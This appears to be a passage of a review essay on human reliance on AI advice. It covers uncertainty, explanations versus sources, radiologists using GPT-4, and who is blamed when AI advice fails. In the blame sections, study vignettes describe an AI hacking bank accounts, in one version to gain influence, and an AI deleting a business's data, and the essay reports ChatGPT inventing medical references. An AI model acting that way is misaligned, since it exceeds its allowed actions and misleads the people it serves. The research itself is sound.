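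Experiments that measure both intolerance of uncertainty and reliance on AI advice are hard to find. In *Show or Suppress?* (2021), an experiment on AI explanations, participants rated statements such as "The smallest doubt can stop me from acting" before the trials. The researchers included these questions only to check whether personality was distorting their results. In a Chinese study, *谁更听信AI?* ("Who is more likely to believe AI?"), 舒, 贾 and 何 examined how the adoption of AI advice relates to attachment anxiety, roughly the fear of being abandoned by other people. They warn that people high in that trait may overvalue algorithms and adopt wrong suggestions. Researchers could study intolerance of uncertainty in a similar way.

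A good experiment would start with the 12-item questionnaire. Participants would then answer each test question on their own, decide whether to open the AI's text, and give a final answer or say "I don't know". The text would sometimes be wrong. Researchers could then use Schemmer and colleagues' two scores to distinguish the three possibilities.

| Compared with other people, those high in the trait would... | If they want an answer | If they avoid AI | If they want to check |
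|---|---|---|---|
| Open the AI's text | More often | Less often | More often |
| Switch to the AI's answer when only it is right | More often | Less often | More often |
| Keep their own answer when only it is right | Less often | More often | More often |

People who choose to open the text may differ from those who don't, so a second group should see it automatically. Hedging half the answers would also be useful. If people with a high intolerance of uncertainty want to end their doubt, an answer that begins "I'm not sure, but" satisfies them less, and they may rephrase the question until the chatbot sounds certain.

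This experiment would need roughly 200 people to detect a correlation of 0.2, about the size of the link between intolerance of uncertainty and fear of AI. Even then, it would not show causation, because the trait is not randomly assigned. Researchers could randomly assign people to the exercise about Sarah, but its effects on indecisiveness were inconsistent. Any effect on reliance would probably be even smaller, and detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 people per group.

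### Uncertain situations

Researchers have studied uncertain situations more than people who dislike uncertainty. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) reported nine studies with 4,820 participants, who were less willing to use even the best possible algorithm when the outcome was inherently hard to predict. Dietvorst and Bharti attribute this to people caring much more about the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one than about the difference between two bad forecasts.

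Suppose an algorithm predicts how long patients will take to recover and is always off by four days. A doctor is exactly right half the time and off by nine days the other half, so the doctor's average error is 4.5 days, larger than the algorithm's. If people's displeasure grows with the square root of the error, their average displeasure is √4 = 2 with the algorithm and (0 + √9)/2 = 1.5 with the doctor. They would therefore prefer the doctor, accepting a larger average error for a chance of a perfect answer.

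This seems to conflict with the puzzle and film experiments, in which unsure people readily followed AI. One difference is that those questions had definite answers, which an AI might get right, whereas nobody can know exactly when a patient will recover. A chatbot's fluent text could also make a precise answer seem possible when it isn't, which would weaken the reluctance that Dietvorst and Bharti found. Their studies were about forecasts rather than chatbot text, so they can't show whether this happens.

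Difficulty may also make people warier of AI. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* reports two experiments in which participants took longer to evaluate advice from AI than from a human. The researchers infer from the response times that people needed more evidence before accepting or rejecting the AI's advice. People agreed with AI less on difficult cases, but only in the second experiment.

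On personal questions, people seem more willing to hand the decision to a machine than to a person. Cheng and colleagues asked 520 people to discuss an upcoming relationship or work decision they were unsure about. All of them talked to a language model, but while some knew this, others believed they were talking to another participant. The researchers counted messages that asked the other party to supply a judgment, such as "What should my fitness goals be?", but not messages that asked for ways to identify goals.

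People asked the recipient to make a judgment for them in 20.0% of messages to the AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed human. Some of the gap could come from writing style, since the model playing a human may have written differently. The experiment also measured what people asked for, not whether they followed the reply.

Cheng and colleagues also analysed 140,834 messages from 52 people who donated their chat histories. Over almost four years, the share of personal questions that handed judgment over to AI rose. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named the role they gave AI most often, so surveys of how people use chatbots may be quite inaccurate. After seeing the analysis, one donor explained, "I doubt myself a LOT", and another wrote that they asked AI to make decisions when they were under stress. These comments fit the idea that people use AI to end doubt, but self-doubt and stress differ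 from intolerance of uncertainty. The sample was small and included only people who already used chatbots for personal matters.

AI can create doubt as well as end it. In an experiment led by Penn State researchers, 135 adults had a short online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor, who recommended cognitive behavioural therapy. They could then get a second opinion from an AI assistant, which either agreed or disagreed. According to the university's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026), disagreement made the medical question seem more uncertain and the doctor seem lazier, while agreement made the recommendation more credible.

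These effects appeared only among people who found Dr. Alex human-like, a little over half the sample, so they are based on fairly few people. The university's account gives no effect sizes. Disagreement created more uncertainty for people who believed machines are more accurate and objective than humans.

Some added doubt may be appropriate, since disagreement between two competent advisors is a reason to be less sure. But the researchers had told the assistant to disagree, and the participants could not tell whether its objection was sound. If a chatbot tells the patient with the swollen calf that his doctor's scan is unnecessary, he may doubt a correct decision. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, suggests that doctors explain why the AI might disagree, for example because its data come mostly from patients unlike the one they are treating.

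## Explanations and sources

Chatbots usually give reasons for a diagnosis. Suppose one tells a doctor that her patient's swollen calf is probably a muscle strain, and that a clot is unlikely "because he has not travelled recently". She knows he flew recently, so she can see that the answer rests on a mistake. Suppose instead the chatbot writes that strains are a common cause of calf pain and often cause swelling. Both statements are true and may convince her that the chatbot is knowledgeable about medicine, but neither shows whether this patient has a clot.

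An explanation can give readers material for checking the answer, or it can act as a sign of competence that makes checking seem unnecessary. In both cases, people should follow right answers more often when the AI explains them. When the answer is wrong, readers should be less likely to follow it if they use the explanation to check it, and more likely if they take the explanation as a sign of competence.

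An explanation in this sense gives reasons for the answer, but the model may not have used those reasons to reach it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes explanations that are plausible to readers from those that are faithful to the model's process, and warns that an explanation can be persuasive without being faithful. If the doctor checks the chatbot's reasons and finds that they are all true, she has learned something about calves, but the model may have reached its answer another way.

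### Early experiments with explanations

Researchers hoped that explanations would help people catch an AI's mistakes. In early experiments, people made more accurate decisions when the AI explained its advice, but this doesn't show that they got better at catching its mistakes. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared eight studies, and in all of them the AI alone was more accurate than people working with it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the AI, while the AI scored 87.0%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

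Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. About 100 online workers in each group judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the exam questions. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the exam answer.

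Explanations did not reliably improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, people scored 89% with the confidence figure alone and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words supporting its answer. Explanations generally made people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The exception was the book reviews, where highlighting the supporting words raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could easily see the AI's mistakes there, and everyone learned after each answer whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these mistakes and came to rely on the AI less.

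The researchers also tried an explanation that highlighted words supporting both sides when the AI was unsure, so a reader who might have stopped at a review's friendly opening also saw its hostile ending. People then agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, as intended, but their final answers were no more accurate.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people seldom examine each explanation, because that takes effort, and instead form a general view of the AI's competence. In their experiment, participants looked at a photograph of a meal and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI recommended a replacement and, as its explanation, listed the ingredients it had recognised. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph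 could see what was missing. Participants who saw the explanation from the start still followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 64% of the time.

The researchers also tested three forms of cognitive forcing. Some participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance on the AI to 48% for the choice of ingredient. For the full decision, which included choosing a replacement, the drop from 30% to 26% could be due to chance.

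| Chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost by following wrong advice. It raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions the AI got wrong, which should have added nearly five points overall. Overall accuracy rose by only one point, which implies that people did about five points worse when the AI was right, evidently because making them think first led them to reject some good advice too.

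The paper's evidence that people dislike cognitive forcing is weaker than it sounds, though the paper is often cited for this. Participants found these designs more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. The paper has clearer evidence that people who liked and trusted a system more did worse when it was wrong.

In most experiments on reliance, participants give their own answer before they see the AI's advice. This is a form of cognitive forcing, so these experiments may underestimate how often people follow wrong advice.

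### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues offered a way to reconcile such results in a 2023 paper, separate from their paper on highlighted code. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of checking. In their experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the answer less work than doing the task.

Suppose a pharmacist wants to know which two of a patient's drugs interact. Working it out herself takes 15 minutes. A chatbot names a pair, and she believes it is wrong one time in five. If it quotes the relevant line from a drug reference, she can check the answer in three minutes. If it gives a long argument about how the liver processes each drug, checking takes ten minutes. Either check would reveal a mistake, and she would then have to spend the 15 minutes working out the answer herself. A mistake she doesn't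 catch takes an hour to fix.

| What she does | Expected time |
|---|---|
| Accepts the answer | 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes |
| Does the task herself | 15 minutes |
| Checks the quotation | 3 + 0.2 × 15 = 6 minutes |
| Checks the argument | 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 13 minutes |

She should check the quotation, but if the chatbot gives only the argument, accepting the answer is slightly quicker than checking. She would then over-rely on the chatbot whenever it is wrong, even though she is neither lazy nor gullible. If the stakes were higher and a mistake took 100 minutes to put right, accepting the answer would lose her 20 minutes on average, so even the long argument would be worth checking.

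The example also shows how the two accounts fit together. Suppose the chatbot's fluent answer convinces her that the chatbot is wrong only one time in 20. Accepting the answer now seems to lose her three minutes on average, while checking the quotation would take 3 + 0.05 × 15 = 3.75 minutes. She no longer checks even the quotation, although the chatbot is as unreliable as before. An explanation can therefore make checking faster and still discourage it, if it makes the AI seem more competent than it is.

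People don't calculate like this, and a pharmacist has duties that a count of minutes leaves out. The calculation also can't show how well a particular explanation works, because that depends on how much the reader knows.

### Three formats for radiologists

Doctors might use explanations better than online workers do, because they can compare the reasons with what they know. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 radiologists in the United States. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans, and wrote the diagnosis in their own words. One group had no AI, and the others saw advice from a version of GPT-4 in one of three formats.

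- **Standard output:** one diagnosis, with little or no explanation.
- **Differential diagnosis:** the five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a short justification.
- **Chain of thought:** one diagnosis, with the reasoning set out step by step.

| | Standard output | Differential diagnosis | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first in list), 80% (anywhere in list) | 80% |
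| Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.8 to 11.8 | −4.0 to 9.0 | 5.3 to 19.2 |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | – |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

For the differential diagnosis, following the model means choosing the first diagnosis in the list. Radiologists who saw the chain of thought were the most accurate, scoring 7.2 points higher than those who saw the standard output. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists detect the model's errors.

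The last row doesn't support that conclusion very well. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with a chain of thought as with the standard output, even though the chain of thought was three times as long. The extra reasoning didn't noticeably help them reject bad advice or make them easier to mislead. This is somewhat reassuring for people who worry that fluent prose makes wrong advice more dangerous, but the standard output still averaged 63 words, and the formats were not always wrong about the same patients.

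Part of the improvement may have come from better advice. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. One extra correct diagnosis could raise the radiologists' accuracy by up to five percentage points, if all of them followed it and would otherwise have been wrong.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this effect in two ways. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether the advice was correct, the chain of thought still had an advantage. They also ran a comparison using only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. On those cases, radiologists scored 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the standard output, 95.8% with the differential diagnosis and 94.0% with the chain of thought, which had no significant advantage. This comparison leaves out the cases where the formats gave different advice, so it could easily miss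 a real benefit. Still, it makes the benefit of step-by-step explanations less certain than the headline figure of 12.2 points suggests.

The results for the differential diagnosis are more surprising. Doctors list possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early, yet the radiologists who saw a list usually accepted its first entry even when it was wrong. The right diagnosis was second on the list in three of the 20 cases and missing in four others. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything that isn't on it. They cite older research by Fischhoff on how people judge whether a branching diagram of possible faults is complete.

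In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, showing people evidence for the alternative answer made them agree with an uncertain AI less often. One difference may be that these participants could see that evidence in the review itself, while the radiologists saw a short justification for each diagnosis, also written by GPT-4.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots also offer links to sources outside the model's own text. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of explanations and links. They first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and one participant believed its answer until they looked at the sources.

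Participants then answered the same questions again, with suggested follow-up prompts such as "Explain step by step". They gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They saw answers from "Theta", a fictional language model that was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

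| | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Followed wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Confidence after right answers (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| Confidence after wrong answers (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
| Wanted to ask more after right answers | 71.4% | 28.2% | 34.4% | 12.7% |
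| Wanted to ask more after wrong answers | 65.3% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 25.6% |

Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Sources made people follow right answers more often and wrong answers less often, which few of the hedges and displays in earlier sections did.

The last two rows show that people treated an explanation as a sign of competence. When an answer came with only an explanation, people were much less likely to want to ask a further question, and the drop was about as large for wrong answers as for right ones. When an answer came with only sources, they were noticeably more curious about wrong answers than right ones.

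People who saw neither an explanation nor sources followed the AI's wrong answers more often than its right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers probably seemed more plausible. As in the puzzle experiments, many participants would have given the wrong answer anyway, but the researchers had no group without AI, so they couldn't measure how many.

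The best format also depends on how often the AI is right. Theta was right 50% of the time, and people were right 52.6% of the time with sources alone and 47.7% with explanations alone. If they behaved the same way with an AI that was right 80% of the time, those figures would be about 65% and 66%. They would be right about 69% of the time with both sources and explanations, and 80% if they copied every answer. As in the early studies, explanations would help only by making people defer to the AI more.

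### How people used the links

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one every time they could. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not open them and 19.5% for those who had no links. When participants opened a link, they spent about twice as long on the question, 2.11 minutes rather than 1.08.

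People who opened links may already have been more careful, so the difference doesn't show exactly how much the links helped. Even among them, 63% gave the wrong answer. The linked pages were real and relevant, and they seemed mostly accurate. But a reader given a long page about Brazil's population still has to find two figures and divide one by the other. Compared with the options in the pharmacist's example, this takes less work than starting from nothing but more than checking a quoted line.

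Readers can also take links as a sign of competence. Some participants wrote that an answer with sources seemed more credible, and 29 said they had gone against Theta because it gave none. This was a poor way to judge answers in the experiment, where the presence of links had nothing to do with whether the answer was right. It would be worse with a chatbot that supplies bad links, because a reader who never opens them can't tell them from good ones. Kim and colleagues cite a case study in which ChatGPT invented medical references, and an evaluation of AI search engines that often found statements their sources did not support.

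Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions that revealed the mistake, while none of the 12 for right answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half.

When a wrong answer came with a consistent explanation, 83.3% of participants followed it, compared with 69.7% when the explanation contradicted itself and 73% when there was no explanation. The contradictions seem to have cancelled the harm done by the explanation, but little more. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, which occurred in only three questions, and those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. The researchers had also asked ChatGPT to explain why the wrong answer was correct, and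 a model may contradict itself more often than usual when it has to justify an answer it was given.

A contradiction in an explanation is a useful warning because it doesn't make readers doubt right answers. But nine of the 12 wrong explanations here contained no contradiction, and newer models may contradict themselves less often while still making mistakes. That would leave readers worse off if they treat consistency as proof that an answer is right.

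### Persuasive explanations

If people treat an explanation as a sign of competence, a more persuasive one should make them rely on the AI more. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people recruited online. Participants read a table of facts about a person and predicted whether a student would pass a course, or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. All of them saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three-quarters also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers preregistered three predictions.

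| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy falls as explanations become more persuasive | No significant difference between the formats (p = 0.44) |
| Reliance rises as explanations become more persuasive | Higher with neutral explanations than with none (p = 0.03), less clearly higher with somewhat persuasive ones, and no further rise with extremely persuasive ones |
| Confidence matches accuracy best without persuasion | No evidence that the format mattered |

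Only the prediction about reliance held, and only in part. Adding a neutral explanation increased reliance, but making the explanation more persuasive did not increase it further. The extremely persuasive versions contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off. They also slowed people down, even though timing started only after the whole text had appeared.

In an exploratory analysis, explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling when to follow it. This may be because the explanations gave them little help in this task. People could check in the table that a student had missed two classes, but not whether such facts meant the student would pass. When an outcome is hard to predict from the available facts, an explanation can state those facts accurately and still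 support the wrong answer.

Persuasion could still be harmful, even though the experiment found no difference in accuracy. With 80 people in each format, it could have missed a modest effect. The participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right, which patients seldom do, so an overblown explanation for a wrong prediction soon lost credibility.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, May 2026) reports that well-written explanations of energy forecasts raised the confidence of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 without improving their decisions. These two models made the 2,730 judgments and had also written the explanations, so the results are not evidence about human readers. The study also used a placebo explanation to test whether confidence rises because of what a text contains or merely because there is some text. This test would be worth repeating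 with people. If their confidence rose as much with the placebo as with a real explanation, that would be strong evidence that they take explanations as a sign of competence.

### Which explanations expose errors

A reader can test an explanation by asking whether the chatbot could have defended the opposite answer equally well. Kim and colleagues came close to testing this directly, because their materials included ChatGPT's explanations for both the right and the wrong answer to every question. Without sources, participants rated how well the explanations justified the answer at 5.52 out of 7 when it was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so they could not use how convincing an explanation seemed to decide whether to believe it.

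Explanations help readers catch errors when they include something readers can check against a source other than the model, such as a photograph of a meal, a line in a drug reference, or a patient's own account of his week. The check also has to be quick, and readers have to do it, but most people in these experiments did not. Readers miss errors most easily when the explanation is consistent, makes true but general statements, or lists enough possibilities to look complete.

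By this standard, "he has not travelled recently" is the most useful thing the chatbot could have written about the swollen calf, even though it is false. Chatbots often don't state such assumptions, and a doctor can't spot a missing fact in a text that never mentions it. Ren and colleagues' method of comparing a patient's account with the typical signs of a diagnosis could help if the doctor saw the comparison. If she read "recent long journey: not mentioned", she would know what to add before relying on the answer.

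## Who is blamed when AI advice turns out wrong

Suppose the doctor accepts the chatbot's answer that the swollen calf is a muscle strain and sends the patient home, and the clot in his calf then travels to his lungs. She may feel responsible. His family may blame her, the chatbot, the company that made it or the hospital that bought it. A court may make someone pay damages. Researchers measure felt responsibility, blame and punishment separately, and one can be high when another is low. For example, a doctor can feel terrible about a decision that her colleagues consider reasonable.

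It also matters who made the final decision. Here the chatbot only gave advice, and the doctor chose whether to scan. The hospital would have delegated the decision if it had let a program sort its patients and the program had sent this one home before any doctor saw him. Blame displacement, a shift of blame from the person who decided to the system that advised or acted, seems easier after delegation, because nobody at the hospital chose to send this particular patient home.

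### Felt responsibility

Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri (2019), in *Following wrong suggestions*, asked people to imagine going to a shop for a particular phone, accepting a suggestion to buy another model at the same price, and later realising that their first choice would have suited them better. The suggestion came from a shop clerk in one version and from an algorithm-based website in the other.

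People rated their responsibility for the choice on a scale from 1 to 10, averaging 6.6 after following the website and 8.4 after following the clerk. When they imagined the same situation a year later, the averages were 6.4 and 8.1. Only the difference in the year-later ratings was statistically significant (p = 0.04, compared with 0.09 for the first ratings). The researchers had also expected differences in regret, guilt and disappointment, but found none.

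This evidence is weak, partly because the researchers kept only 38 of the 85 people they recruited. A sales clerk is also a poor stand-in for an expert, since people may blame themselves for letting a clerk talk them out of their first choice. Beretta and colleagues acknowledge that the website may have seemed more neutral than the clerk. Answers also varied much more after the website's suggestion than after the clerk's, so some people may have felt fully responsible while others felt hardly responsible.

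Other experiments found no difference. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, cite earlier work in which people felt they shared responsibility equally with human and AI advisors. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, describe an experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp in which people deciding how to divide money felt about as responsible and guilty when they shared the decision with a machine as with another person.

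### Delegating a task to a machine

After Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, Lufthansa's fares rose sharply, and Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's cartel office replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". Feier and colleagues tested whether individuals can avoid blame in this way.

In a laboratory experiment at a German university, 149 people each solved ten visual puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or those of an agent would count. For 76 people the agent was another participant, and 35 of them delegated. For the other 73 it was an algorithm programmed to perform as well as the people in the room, and 41 delegated. The researchers then picked one of the ten answers at random, and a third participant received extra money if it was right.

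That third participant could raise or lower the decider's pay by up to €4. They set an amount for each possible case without knowing what the decider had done.

| Average change to the decider's pay (10 units = €1) | After a right answer | After a wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Could delegate to a person** | | | |
| Used own work | +20.28 | +7.29 | 12.99 |
| Delegated | +20.94 | +8.26 | 12.68 |
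| **Could delegate to a machine** | | | |
| Used own work | +23.78 | +8.53 | 15.25 |
| Delegated | +27.00 | +12.96 | 14.04 |

People received a reward on average even after a wrong answer, so "blame" here means a smaller reward. People who delegated to a machine that was wrong received 4.43 units more than people whose own work was wrong (p = 0.041). Delegating to a person made a difference of only 0.97 units, which could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to a machine but not to another person.

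The table is weaker evidence for that conclusion than the p-value implies. The researchers tested each difference separately but did not report a test of whether 4.43 is reliably larger than 0.97. People who delegated to the machine also received 3.22 units more after a right answer, although that difference was not significant. Participants may therefore have approved of using the machine whatever the result. A wrong answer reduced the reward by 14.04 units for people who delegated to the machine and by 15.25 for people who used their own work, so by this measure delegating made the penalty for a wrong answer about 12 cents smaller.

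### Punishment after bad advice

Leib and colleagues mention lawyers who were fined $1,000 to $15,000 for relying on AI advice. Their experiment tested whether people punish a decision differently when it was based on advice from an AI rather than a person.

Deciders chose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while a charity received 40. Some first read advice to be selfish or to share, written either by a person or by GPT-4. Then 633 people in the United States judged the choices. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and the decider lost three points for each one spent.

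| Advice before a selfish choice | Points spent on punishment, human advisor | Points spent on punishment, AI advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Share | 6.21 | 6.03 |

People spent 5.41 points on punishing a selfish choice made without advice. They spent less when the decider had received selfish advice, so the advice served as a partial excuse, but it made no difference whether a human or an AI had written it. The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of more than about a third of a point.

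The evaluators also divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (the decider was fully responsible) to 100 (the advisor was). When a decider followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 for human advisors and 35.7 for AI, so the evaluators held the decider mostly responsible in both cases. The two-point difference was statistically significant, but the researchers describe this part of the study as exploratory.

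Leib and colleagues suggest reasons why responsibility differed slightly and punishment did not. Punishing cost the evaluators money, and they may not have thought a small difference in responsibility was worth paying for. The responsibility question also asked about both the decider and the advisor, while the punishment question asked only about the decider.

These results seem to contradict those of Feier and colleagues partly because the two experiments made different comparisons. Leib and colleagues compared AI advice with human advice, while Feier and colleagues found that blame shifted when people delegated to a machine instead of doing the work themselves. In Leib and colleagues' experiment, following an AI's selfish advice also reduced punishment compared with having no advice. The studies do disagree about whether involving another person gives the same protection as involving a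 machine, and the difference between advice and delegation may explain this. Someone who delegates a puzzle to an algorithm never sees its answer and can't correct it, whereas someone who reads advice can still refuse it, which gives observers a reason to hold them responsible whether the advisor was a person or an AI.

The measures may matter too. In Feier and colleagues' experiment, the people judging had gained or lost from the decision, and they could give or take money at no cost to themselves. In the other experiment, they were outsiders who had to pay to punish. One experiment also involved honest mistakes on a puzzle, while the other involved a choice to keep money from a charity. A better test would use one task throughout, vary whether the machine's answer is final or open to correction, and measure felt responsibility, blame and punishment in both cases.

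Neither experiment closely matches the doctor's situation. The participants who chose between themselves and a charity knew what each option would do, so they couldn't claim that the advice had misled them about the facts. The doctor could claim this, though people might reply that she should have checked.

### The system, its developer and its user

Blame can also fall on the company that built a system or the organisation that used it. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, studied blame of the system, the company and the organisation in experiments with 1,153 people. In one, 406 participants read about a hospital whose AI system assessed emergency patients. A woman arrived after three days of nausea and discomfort in her left arm, which are common signs of a heart attack, and the system classed her as non-critical. Depending on the version, after eight hours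 she either received medication or died of a heart attack, and the system gave no reason for its decision, a medical reason, or the discriminatory reason that she was a woman.

The medical reason did not noticeably change how much people blamed anyone. The discriminatory reason mainly increased blame for the developer, and the patient's death mainly increased blame for the hospital. Both had only small effects on blame for the AI system. A simple explanation did not increase blame for the developer or the hospital here, although some scholars hope that AI explanations will help keep people accountable.

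How much people blamed the system depended on whether they thought a machine could deserve blame. About 37% of participants mentioned the developer or the hospital when explaining their answer, and they blamed the system less than the others did. Across the three studies, people who thought machines could deserve blame blamed them as much as they blamed the humans involved.

In the hospital case, the AI decided by itself. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) varied how much the AI decided. In every version, an AI hacked into bank accounts to get money. The user had told it to hack them, had asked it only to make money, or had asked for neither, in which case the AI sought money to gain influence. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much the user and the AI were each to blame.

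| Who made the choices | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the method | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user chose the goal and the AI chose the method | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants blamed the user much less when the AI chose the method, but letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. They rated the user and the AI on separate scales, so they could blame one without excusing the other. Even an AI that only followed orders received a rating of 47. A scale that divides a fixed amount of responsibility, like the one Leib and colleagues used, can't measure blame for the user and the AI independently.

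Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that a human hacked the accounts on an AI's instructions. People judged the human to be more of a cause than an AI in the same role. When the story included the developer, people saw the user as less of a cause but did not change their view of the AI.

A doctor who reads an AI suggestion and then chooses the treatment is most like the user in the first row, because the final decision is hers. She would probably get most of the blame, although people may judge an honest mistake differently from bank fraud.

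### The nearest human

M. C. Elish argued in 2019 that the human closest to an automated system can be blamed for failures they had little control over. She called this person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the technology by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. A doctor who has to approve hundreds of AI reports a day would be in this position if she were blamed for an error she had no time to find.

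Other writers expect the opposite, that people will use machines as scapegoats. Feier and colleagues' results fit that view a little better, while the role swap in Carro and Lagnado's experiment fits Elish's. Research on machines and humans that make similar mistakes gives mixed results. Carro and Lagnado cite experiments on autonomous vehicles in which people blamed the system more than the human, and healthcare research in which people blamed both about equally.

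*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) examined trust rather than blame. Its 157 participants played students who got a course schedule from a human advisor, sometimes with AI support. All of them ended up with a valid schedule. When the advisor made a mistake along the way, participants trusted the advisor less, but they did not trust the AI more when it corrected the mistake. Trust depended on the human's performance even when an AI was visibly involved. However, the mistakes were the advisor's own, so the study does not show whether people blame a human for an AI's mistakes.

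US law doesn't treat an AI system as a person, so it can't be a defendant or pay compensation. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined who takes on the share of fault that people assign to the AI. The researchers asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors in two of four cases involving harm, such as an AI system deleting a business's data. Participants divided fault among the victim, the company that ran the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Of the 190 included in this analysis, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that the AI could not legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

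Three participants began with the same division and ended with different ones.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

A gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. B divided the company's, the user's and the victim's shares by 0.85, which kept them in roughly the same proportions. C increased the victim's and the user's shares and reduced the company's, though nobody had learned anything new about the case.

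If the company should absorb the AI's share of the blame, some of that share "leaked" to the victim or user in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). If everyone's share should rise in proportion, blame leaked in only 26 of 95 (27%). How often blame leaks therefore depends largely on who should take over the AI's share, which is a legal and moral question that the experiment can't answer.

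In those 26 answers, the excess went to the victim alone in 10, to the user alone in 13 and to both in three. The victim, like the user, therefore risks taking some of the AI's blame. Jurors might decide that the patient with the swollen calf should have mentioned his flight. In many US states, a victim's compensation falls by his share of the fault. If his injury were worth $100,000, he would receive $15,000 less under C's second answer than under A's. Under the strictest rule, which some states still use, a victim with any fault gets nothing.

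### Doctors who follow or overrule AI

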